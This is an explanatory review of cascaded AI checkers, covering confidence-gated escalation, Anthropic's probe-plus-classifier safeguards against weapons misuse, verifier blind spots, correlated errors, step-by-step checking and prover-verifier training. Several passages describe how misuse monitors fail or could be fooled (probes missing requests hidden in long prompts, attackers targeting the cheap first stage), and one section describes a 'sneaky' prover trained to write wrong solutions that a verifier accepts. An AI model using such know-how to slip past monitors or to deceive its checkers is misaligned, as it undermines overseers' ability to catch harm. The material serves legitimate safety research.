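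*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with a similar title, tested Jev and Astra on a different job, mostly choosing the better of two answers. The researchers fixed a confidence threshold of 90% using 96 pairs, then applied it to 1,610 others from two benchmarks. RewardBench covers ordinary preferences, and JudgeBench contains difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. They later ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sets, choosing a separate threshold for each set.

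| Test | Jev alone | Cascade | Astra alone | Share escalated | Cost relative to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New sets, live | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Across all 1,610 pairs, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than Astra at 41% of the cost. The gate escalated 85% of Jev's errors, and the other 15% account for only about 1.4 points of the cascade's 6.6% error rate. The rest came from escalated pairs that Astra got wrong.

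Li and colleagues also compared the gate with random escalation, matched for cost, on a larger set of 4,850 judgements. The gate scored 90.2% and random escalation 89.0%. This suggests that, unlike in the study of claims, Jev's confidence helped identify which judgements to escalate, although they did not fix the threshold for this comparison in advance.

The results differed on JudgeBench because Astra corrected a larger share of Jev's errors there, 60 of 75 compared with 34 of 100 on the 495 claims. Jev's confidence predicted its errors about as well on JudgeBench, with an AUROC of 0.73, as it did on the claims. Because Astra could correct so many of the errors, even a mediocre gate was worth using, provided it escalated most of the pairs.

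For the live test, Li and colleagues used a cautious rule to choose thresholds. They ran both models on 100 labelled pairs from each set and recorded $d_i$ for each pair, which is 1 if the cascade was right and Astra wrong, −1 if the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They then took the cheapest threshold that satisfied

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02,$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of these values, $s_d$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of pairs. The rule requires a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two percentage points. In one set, a threshold of 90% lost exactly two points on the 100 pairs, which would satisfy a rule based on the average alone. The pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the rule moved to 95%.

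In simulations with the earlier benchmarks, thresholds chosen on the average alone lost more than two points in 40–50% of trials. The cautious rule reduced that share to about 5%, and to under 1% when each benchmark had its own threshold. But the rule is more expensive. In the live test, where Jev was weak, it escalated three quarters of the pairs and saved only a quarter of Astra's fee.

### When confidence is a usable gate

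These results support using confidence as a gate when the second checker can correct many of the first checker's mistakes and the first is less confident when it is wrong. An operator can test both conditions by running both checkers on every example in a labelled sample from the intended task, then comparing the gate with escalating the same number of claims at random. A good result on one task is weak evidence that the gate will work on another. Li and colleagues found that Jev's confidence was much less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. When Jev had to find hallucinations in general prose without a reference text, its confidence detected its own mistakes with an AUROC of 0.498, about chance, so no threshold would have helped.

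A confidence gate helps less when both stages make the same mistakes, even if confidence is informative. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had Jev and three inexpensive language models grade texts against written criteria. On Jev's 84 most confident errors across seven sets of texts, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The gate would keep these verdicts, and escalating them would rarely have helped. With the language models as the second stage, the best cascade starting with Jev was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with a threshold chosen to fit the test data.

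A simpler rule may work as well as confidence for deciding what to escalate. On artificial arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that disagreement among a small model's answers predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.830. Counting the digits and operations in the question, which requires no model, gave 0.839. On school mathematics problems, however, disagreement predicted errors much better than an estimate of difficulty did, and using it to decide what to escalate beat random escalation by up to 9.3 points.

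Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found a similar result with models that score candidate answers to pick the best one. They compressed a small scoring model and sent its close calls to a larger one. This recovered 84% of the accuracy gap between the two models with about half the scoring compute. But always rescoring a fixed number of the top candidates did slightly better with the same compute.

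Measuring confidence can also cost more than it saves. Pishehvar and colleagues' cascade needed ten answers from the small model to decide whether to escalate. At its most accurate setting, it cost an estimated 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for the larger model alone. With five answers, some settings cost less than the larger model alone and were at least as accurate. Jev and Burleigh's small models avoid this problem because they return confidence values in the same call as the verdict.

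A single threshold can treat groups of users differently. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), which studies cascades across four languages, notes that if a model tends to be more confident in one language than another, a common threshold will escalate a different share of inputs in each. The paper compares this with a rule that escalates about the same share in every language. For a checker, the danger is that a language or subject with many confident mistakes would have the fewest claims escalated.

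Splitting claims into parts in the slow stage would make each escalation more expensive. If checking a claim in parts took three Astra calls, the cascade on the 495 claims would cost about $8.70 per thousand claims, nearly as much as having Astra judge every claim whole. That could still be worthwhile if splitting corrected some of the 66 claims that both models got wrong. However, it could correct only the claims that the gate escalated, which would exclude any on which Jev was confident.

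## Screening all conversations and escalating the suspicious ones

Anthropic protects its Claude models with a cascade whose gate checks for signs of danger instead of low confidence. The gate screens every conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the cascade and tested it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

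The classifiers learn from a *constitution*, a written list of the kinds of content Anthropic allows and forbids. A language model generates examples of each kind as training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used this method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) to train the previous generation, which had one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies.

### The probe and the classifier

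The gate is a *linear probe*. As Claude processes text, it computes a large set of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top}\psi_t + b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

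Claude already computes the activations the probe reads, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe is complicated because each label covers a whole exchange (a user's message and Claude's reply), but the probe must score every token. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text even if only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's contribution to the training loss in proportion to $e^{z_t}$, where $z_t$ is its score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens. A token scoring 3 counts about 400 times as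 much as one scoring −3. The probe can therefore rate the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with little effect on the loss, but a confident false alarm increases the loss sharply.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier. It reads the reply together with the message that prompted it, since a reply can look harmless until a reader sees the question. The system then combines both scores:

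$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7 and the reply continues. The final score still includes the probe's score because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do. Shared mistakes limited the cascade of Jev and Astra.

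### A flag leads to a second look

In the test on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system refused 0.05%, or about 110 escalations for every refusal. If every escalation caused a refusal, Claude would refuse about one request in 18.

A false alarm from the probe only uses some extra compute, so Anthropic can set the threshold low and catch more harmful exchanges. Suppose a lower threshold doubled the escalation rate to 11%. The classifier's workload would double, but users would see more refusals only where the combined score was also high. If the newly escalated exchanges led to refusals as often as the others, the refusal rate would rise to only 0.1%. It would probably rise less, because these exchanges had lower probe scores.

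Google also uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade that treats high scores differently. It classifies very high scores as harmful and very low scores as harmless, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. One version had a lower error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars were wide. The cascade avoids running the language model on obvious cases, but it can't correct a false alarm to which the probe gives a very high score.

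Anthropic has since also made flags from its final classifiers less disruptive for users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology question to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions from reaching Fable 5, so many people with legitimate questions received answers from the weaker model. Anthropic later retrained the classifiers, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests.

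### Compute and refusals in each version

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions, with compute scaled so that the previous generation equals 100. The last column shows how many serious vulnerabilities paid testers found per thousand attempts.

| Version | Relative compute | Requests refused | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
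| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Production version, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Reading both sides of each exchange raised the compute required to 150. The two-stage version reduced it by a factor of 5.4 (150 ÷ 27.8), and the production version by a factor of about 43 (150 ÷ 3.5), which the paper rounds to 40.

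The gate accounts for only part of the saving. In the two-stage version, a small language model screened every exchange and escalated about 10% of them. Screening took 21.4 of the 27.8 units of compute (about 77%), and the stronger classifier took the other 6.4. Running that classifier on every exchange would therefore take about 64 units. On this estimate, newer models and more efficient software reduced compute from 150 units to 64, and the gate reduced it from 64 to 27.8, each a little over a factor of two. The paper attributes a factor of three to the updated classifier, which would leave slightly less for the gate.

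The production version saves far more compute because its gate uses almost none. A small language model that runs on all traffic can easily use more compute than a larger one that runs on a tenth of it, and replacing the small model with a probe removes its 21.4 units. Lowering the escalation rate from 10% to 5.5% then reduces the remaining 6.4 units to 3.5, the figure in the table.

The production version refused more requests than either of the two versions before it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for the first generation. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that increase was not statistically significant in its sample of 5,000 conversations. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%.

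### How 3.5 becomes about 1%

Anthropic also states that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute used to run Claude. The table's figure is 3.5 because it compares the safeguards with each other.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model without them. They applied costs per token to a random sample of real queries. If the table's 100 corresponds to that 23.7%, the production version adds

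$$0.035 \times 23.7\% \approx 0.8\%,$$

or roughly 1%. The same conversion gives about 36% for the single exchange classifier and 7% for the two-stage version. It also gives the price of a false alarm from the probe. If escalating 5.5% of exchanges adds 0.8% overall, each escalation costs about 15% of the compute that Claude used on that exchange.

The conversion is only a rough check, because the figures come from different models. The 23.7% figure is for two classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The previous generation in the table used a smaller model to check replies and guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The difference matters because the same safeguard is a smaller share of the total when the guarded model takes more compute to run.

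### Errors that pass the probe

The classifier never sees an exchange that the probe lets through. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of the same idea by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that two-stage systems sometimes scored slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first stage removed some of the classifier's false alarms. The study warned that this advantage might disappear if attackers found the first stage easier to fool.

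A probe can also fail when the traffic changes. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe on short prompts and found that it missed 88% of cyberattack requests placed in very long ones. A redesigned probe, also trained on short prompts, missed 3%.

Tests of Anthropic's system found too few failures to show precisely how much safer it is. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production version, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties and some of the test questions also changed between campaigns, which makes the rates harder to compare. These rates don't measure the share of harmful exchanges that the system misses in ordinary use. To estimate that, an operator would have to check a random sample of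 the exchanges the probe passed.

The system also screens only for the kinds of harm listed in its constitution, so it would not flag a wrong fiscal year in a company memo. Researchers have trained probes for other problems, including invented names, but each probe needs labelled examples of the problem. Errors in general are harder to label than forbidden subjects because, for example, a labeller has to check a revenue figure against the company's accounts.

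### Scores without reasons

The probe and the classifier each produce a score without splitting the task into parts that a person could check. The cascade therefore uses less compute but doesn't make the checking easier to understand. A reader can learn from the constitution what Anthropic trained the classifiers to detect, but not why they stopped a particular reply.

The probe itself could be more readable. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds probes from *features*, which are patterns in a model's activations that people can often describe in words. Each probe is a short logical rule, such as "flag the text if A or B is present and C is absent". Across 24 classification tasks, the rules used 3.8 features on average and reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for probes with access to about 16,000 features. However, some features have no clear meaning, and knowing which features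 are present does not establish that a request is dangerous.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to a decomposed checker in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. At the AI company Reflection AI, they used a language model to divide conversations into *chunks*, each containing one request, action or explanation. The model then worked through a fixed chart of policy questions for each chunk. When the answer to a question was uncertain, the model worked through more specific questions or followed both branches. It labelled the chunk only if every possible route led to the same verdict.

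This slow process ran only while the researchers were preparing training data. They distilled its verdicts on about a million chunks into a probe that scores every token, so an operator can see where the suspected harm occurs, but not the questions and answers that would justify the verdict. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. It may do worse on difficult cases, because the test labels came from the same slow process and the test excluded chunks on which that process could not settle on a verdict.

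### Adding a decomposed stage

Anthropic could run a process like Reflection AI's on escalated exchanges. A reviewer would then see which passage broke which rule, and could dispute one answer instead of an overall score. But judging each passage on its own would bring back the weakness that led Anthropic to read both sides of an exchange together. Alfano and colleagues avoid this by judging each chunk along with all the conversation before it.

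Keeping the context makes the check use much more compute. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that if a monitor rereads the conversation at every decision point, the amount of text it reads grows with the square of the number of messages. For 20 messages of equal length, it reads the equivalent of 210 messages instead of 20. If a decomposed check used ten times as much compute as the present classifier, the production system's compute would rise from 3.5 to about 35, which is more than the two-stage version used. Storing and reusing earlier computation would reduce the increase.

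To use less compute, the system could run the decomposed check only on exchanges it is about to refuse. These make up 0.05% of traffic, so the extra stage would add about 0.3 units to the 3.5. It would provide reasons for every refusal and could reverse mistaken ones, but it would not find harmful exchanges that the earlier stages had passed.

Delay is a harder problem because users see Claude's replies as it writes them, and even a probe can slow them down. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe with 64 simultaneous users, holding back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared a processor with the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds and output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe a separate processor reduced the loss in output to 0.6%.

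A decomposed check would add at least three steps in sequence: splitting the text, judging the parts (which can happen in parallel) and combining the verdicts. If each step took a second and the check covered 5.5% of exchanges, the average delay would be about 0.17 seconds, but the affected users would wait the full three seconds. The check would also have to run again as the reply grew.

Letting the reply continue during the check avoids a wait but can release harmful text before the check finishes. In an early test by Sharma and colleagues, a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The system can hold an investment memo for a few seconds while a decomposed check runs, because nobody needs to read the memo as the model writes it.

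## Wrong answers that the checker accepts

Holding back a memo for a few seconds is worthwhile only if the checker recognises what is wrong with it. Rajput and colleagues measured how often a checker fails to do this. That is hard to measure on most tasks because someone has to know the truth without relying on the checker, so they used mathematics problems with known answers, which they did not show the checker.

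In their system, a fast model writes a solution and a commercial OpenAI model checks it. The checker reads the problem and the solution and judges the solution as a whole. If it accepts, the user gets the fast model's answer. If it rejects, a stronger model answers instead. A separate program compares the fast model's answer with the known correct answer, only to measure how often the checker was wrong.

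### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

Rajput and colleagues first varied the size of the fast model while keeping GPT-4o-mini as the checker. They tested six versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, on grade-school word problems. The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the version with 0.5 billion parameters (95% confidence interval 8–17%) and 55% of those from the version with 14 billion (44–66%). The three largest versions had similar rates, so the increase seems to level off.

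A more accurate fast model can give users more wrong answers if the checker catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a small model gets 60% of problems wrong and the checker accepts 12% of those errors. About 7% of all answers are then wrong and accepted. If a larger model gets only 20% wrong but the checker accepts 55% of its errors, that rises to 11%. The larger model is much cheaper to run in a cascade, though, because the checker rejects far fewer of its answers.

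The measured blind-spot rates may be too high for the larger models. Even these models got around 70 of 300 grade-school problems wrong, which is a lot for their size. The marking program requires an exact match with the known answer. If it marked some right answers wrong because of their format, the checker was correct to accept them, and the true rate is lower.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Variation in Verification*, with more careful marking. They had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions, and used a language model to catch right answers that the automatic marking had missed. As a checker, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models belong to the same family, so shared tendencies might explain part of this drop. But the pattern held for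 nearly all the checkers, and in knowledge and language problems as well as mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at why this happens. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can easily detect. A stronger model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the finished solution looks sound.

### What a stronger checker costs

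Rajput and colleagues then kept the fast model fixed at 7 billion parameters and changed the checker. The problems were harder, and the fast model got 39% of them wrong. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while two stronger checkers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, accepted about 5% and 9%.

However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, more than the fast model got wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that using a checker that accepts fewer wrong answers cancels the saving, because the expensive model then has to answer nearly half the questions.

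That conclusion attributes too much of the escalation cost to the checker. Of every 100 answers, 39 are wrong, and GPT-4.1 rejects about 37 of these along with roughly nine correct ones. A perfect checker would still reject 39, so most of the escalation cost comes from using a fast model on problems that are too hard for it. The stronger checker also reduces accepted errors from about 16 per 100 answers to two, which could easily justify the extra cost. However, the operator must pay for it to read every answer, including the ones it accepts.

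### Retraining on rejected answers

Each rejected answer comes with a replacement from a stronger model, so it looks like a ready-made training example. Rajput and colleagues tested a loop that trains the fast model on these examples, aiming to improve it and make the cascade cheaper to run over time.

1. The fast model answers a new batch of problems.
2. The checker accepts or rejects each answer.
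3. A stronger model, the teacher, writes a correct solution to each problem whose answer the checker rejected.
4. The fast model trains on all the corrections collected so far, starting again from its original version.
5. The retrained model answers the next batch.

One experiment ran the loop on the 7-billion-parameter model with grade-school problems and GPT-4o-mini as the checker. The checker's estimate of the share of wrong answers reaching users hardly changed from round to round, staying at about 3%. The true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Without retraining, the rate stayed near 13%, so the loop made the system worse. An operator who relied on the checker would not have noticed, because it was mostly re-examining answers it had already accepted.

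A 1.5-billion-parameter model also got worse. Changing the teacher did not help, even when the new teacher came from the same family as the fast model. As training continued, the fast model's output format broke down and its measured error rose towards 100%. Some of those answers may have been right but unreadable to the marking program, in which case the measured error would be higher than the true error.

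Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give different results. The gap between the checker's estimate and the truth is better established, because it was already large without any retraining. The loop's failure is weaker evidence about retraining in general, because Rajput and colleagues used a simple training method and small models, and trained only on the hardest problems. A method that mixed in easier examples might avoid the damage.

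### Why accepted errors would remain

Even a loop that improved the fast model would have trouble removing the errors that the checker accepts. Let $q_0$ be the share of the fast model's answers that are wrong at the start and $\beta_0$ the checker's blind-spot rate. The checker correctly rejects a share $d_0 = q_0(1-\beta_0)$ of all answers and wrongly accepts a share $b_0 = q_0\beta_0$.

The teacher writes corrections only for rejected answers. An accepted error goes to the user, and the loop treats it in the same way as a right answer. It therefore never enters the training data. If each round of training removes a fraction $c$ of the rejected errors and has no effect on the accepted ones, then after round $t$

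$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t.$$

The rejected errors shrink towards zero, while the accepted errors stay at $q_0\beta_0$. If the teacher's replacements are all correct, $q_0\beta_0$ is also the share of the answers users receive that are wrong.

For example, suppose a fast model gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker rejects 180 of these and accepts 120. If each round of training halves the rejected errors, only about six of the 180 remain after five rounds, and rejections fall from 18% of answers to under 1%. The loop saves money, but users still receive 120 wrong answers per 1,000, as they did before the training, because the teacher was already replacing the other 180. The blind-spot rate rises from 40% to 95%, because the checker accepts nearly all the remaining errors.

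In practice, learning to solve one problem often helps with similar ones, so training may also remove some accepted errors. If removing each rejected error also removes $\gamma$ accepted errors on average, the error reaching users settles at

$$q_0\beta_0 - \gamma\,q_0(1-\beta_0).$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, the 120 accepted errors in the example fall to 75. This is why Rajput and colleagues expect a floor near $q_0\beta_0$ or somewhat below it.

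The derivation assumes that the checker always misses the same kinds of error. This may not hold, because the checker missed more errors from stronger models in the paper's comparison of model sizes. If retraining worked, the improved model might make new and more convincing mistakes, and the floor could be higher than the formula predicts.

### The floor and two remedies in a synthetic model

None of the loops with real language models improved the fast model, so Rajput and colleagues could not observe the floor there. They tested for it in a much simpler setting, where a small statistical model sorts points into ten classes. The checker accepts every answer in a fixed region covering 70% of the inputs. Outside that region, it compares the answer with a strong classifier's. The fast model initially gets 44% of its answers wrong, and the checker accepts about three quarters of those errors.

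| Version of the synthetic system | Wrong answers reaching users |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 33% |
| Retraining on corrections | 25% |
| Retraining on corrections and accepted answers | 30% |
| Corrections, with four independent checkers | 14% |
| Corrections, with random audits of 40% of items | 22% |
| Perfect checker | 0% |

Training on corrections removed about a quarter of the accepted errors, lowering the rate from $q_0\beta_0$, which is 33%, to a floor of 25%. The checker estimated the error at under 5%. Treating accepted answers as correct examples raised the floor because the fast model then trained on its own undetected mistakes.

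Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that a floor follows almost automatically from how they built the system. Its checker accepts everything in one region, so errors there can never produce a correction. The experiment shows that the argument is consistent, but an operator can't use it to predict how high the floor would be for a language model or how much each remedy would help.

With four checkers, the system rejects an answer if any of them flags it. Each checker's blind region is chosen independently, so an error gets through only if it falls in all four regions. This reduced the blind-spot rate from 76% to 40%, but every answer needed four checks.

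The audits find the correct answers for randomly chosen items and add the corrections to the training data. They needed far fewer resources than four checkers but lowered the floor less. Only a third of all answers were accepted errors, so most audits went to answers that were right or that the checker would have rejected anyway. Rajput and colleagues suggest auditing the answers the checker is least sure of, but did not test this with real models. Such audits would miss errors that the checker confidently accepts.

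Audits are much more efficient for measuring the error than for removing it. In the experiment with real models, the checker's estimate of the delivered error was 3%, when the true figure was at least 14%. Suppose an operator had verified 100 randomly chosen answers by some other method. The chance of finding ten or more wrong answers would be about 90% if the true error were 14%, but only about one in a thousand if it were 3%. A sample of this size would have shown that the checker's estimate was badly wrong.

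### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Four real checkers would probably be less independent than the synthetic ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A checker that shares a mistake with the fast model will tend to mark that mistake as right. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models for this reason.

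Adding more checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how shared errors affect a series of checks. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and each checker accepts every right answer and catches, on average, 70% of the wrong ones. If the checkers' errors were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checkers' verdicts on wrong answers, only 95.3% would be right, so the user would see about 20 times as many errors as the independent calculation predicts.

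Later checks are less effective because an error that passes the first check is more likely than average to be one that checkers tend to accept. If there are some errors that no checker can recognise, they limit how much additional checks can help. Real checkers also reject some right answers, and Han shows that in some conditions a long series of checks removes right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones. These results come from theory and simulation. Han recommends using a different model family, source of evidence or type of check instead of adding more of the same.

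Studies disagree about how much it helps to use a checker from a different model family than the solver. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the solver's. Checking improved accuracy most when the two models came from different families and least when a model checked its own work.

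*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found much less benefit. The study used linear probes like those in Anthropic's cascade to read verdicts on fixed true-or-false claims from the activations of 15 models from five families. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

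A formula explains why the effect is so small. If each model accepts a share $p$ of false claims and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both accept a share

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

When each model's error rate $p$ is 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering $p$ to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

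The two studies also test different things. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the checkers judged another model's solution and might have favoured one that resembled their own. In the other study, both models judged a bare claim that neither had written. A decomposed checker that sees only a claim and its evidence is closer to the second case. It may gain less from being from a different model family than the fast model, but the fast model's argument is also less able to mislead it.

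Gorbett and colleagues describe a simple way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It cannot expose an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

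### Whether splitting an answer would help

Rajput and colleagues tested only checkers that judge a whole solution. A checker that examines each step might miss fewer errors, and work on mathematical proofs provides some evidence for this.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini check 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. It checked each solution whole, then in halves, then in quarters, and rejected the solution if any check found an error. The blind-spot rate, the share of flawed solutions accepted, was 18%, compared with about 34% for a single check of the whole solution, a figure implied by the paper's other scores. The repeated checks cost 2.4 times as much and lowered the share of correct solutions accepted from 92% to 85%.

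Some of the improvement comes from checking more often rather than from splitting. On a subset of 300 solutions, checking the whole solution 12 times and rejecting it after any objection gave a slightly better overall score than splitting but used about five times as many tokens. Splitting seems to have found many of the same errors with fewer tokens. Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. When Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's rejections of solutions that the graders had passed, ten pointed to serious errors that the graders had missed.

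The benefit also depends on the type of error. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) rewrite a solution as a series of small steps, each of which must state whether it relies on the problem, a calculation or a published result. Separate model calls then judge the steps. The researchers planted errors in 95 proofs to compare this method with checking the whole proof.

| Type of error | Caught by whole-proof check | Caught by step-by-step check |
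|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumption | 62.5% | 90.6% |
| Invented citation | 90% | 100% |
| All types | 83.2% | 94.7% |

The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. Splitting helped where it exposed something the original text had left out, such as an unstated assumption. A wrong number is already in the text, so writing it on a separate line reveals nothing new.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own. Han argues that an operator should measure blind spots on mistakes the fast model makes, because a checker that catches other errors can still miss those. In a test on real answers to 185 expert-level problems, Saldivar and Slivinski found that checking whole solutions was about as precise as their own method when both accepted the same number of answers. But the two methods mostly failed on different problems, so using both could catch more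 errors than either alone.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested checkers on ten flawed proofs written by AI models and 11 valid proofs. One model accepted two of the flawed proofs when it judged each proof as a whole, one when it went sentence by sentence, and none when it had to record the assumptions and sources behind each step. This strictest method also rejected three of the valid proofs. These differences are too small to rule out chance. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to look for flaws in the whole text, although Sun suspects that its training included material about these proofs.

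Splitting sometimes makes checks of factual answers less accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares splitting an answer with judging it whole, using four judge models. Judging the whole answer was more accurate on two of three datasets, by 2 to 16 points. In the dataset with the larger gap, most of the difference came from partly supported answers. Splitting did better on the third dataset, mainly because it recognised more of the unsupported answers. Accepting an unsupported answer is the kind of mistake that the blind-spot rate measures, and a checker can make fewer of these mistakes even if its overall accuracy is lower.

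Splitting is likely to help least when a solution starts from a misunderstanding. If a fast model reads "at most" as "at least", every later step can follow correctly from the wrong starting point. Saldivar and Slivinski check the starting point against the original problem separately, but they acknowledge that a subtle misreading can still pass. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern of early mistakes followed by consistent reasoning in stronger models, so splitting may do little about the errors that made the blind spot grow with model size. To test this directly, researchers could repeat Rajput and colleagues' comparison of the six Qwen models using a checker that judges each step.

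## Rewriting an answer so that a weaker model can check it

A checker tends to catch more errors when the answer sets out its reasoning clearly. A long, tangled solution can hide a mistake that would be obvious in a short, orderly one. Some researchers therefore train models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The weaker model stands in for a person, who may eventually have to judge work beyond their own ability.

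### Training against a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a small one, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth the size of the prover. The prover's prompt gives it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, training rewards solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one.

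In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers and solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the prover then trains against it. A solution that the verifier scores below the batch average gets a reward of −1. A solution scored above the average gets a reward equal to its margin over the average if its correctness matches the prover's role, and a penalty of the same size if it doesn't.

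Each new verifier is trained on the tricks that worked on earlier ones, so the wrong solutions become subtler. One from the first round adds 45 and 90 and gets 110. One from a later round works out how much two flatmates should each pay for floor paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. It correctly adds up the floor area to 1,150 square feet but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, then rounds up to four gallons and gets $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate should pay $75. A checker that recomputed every line would catch this, but someone reading quickly might not.

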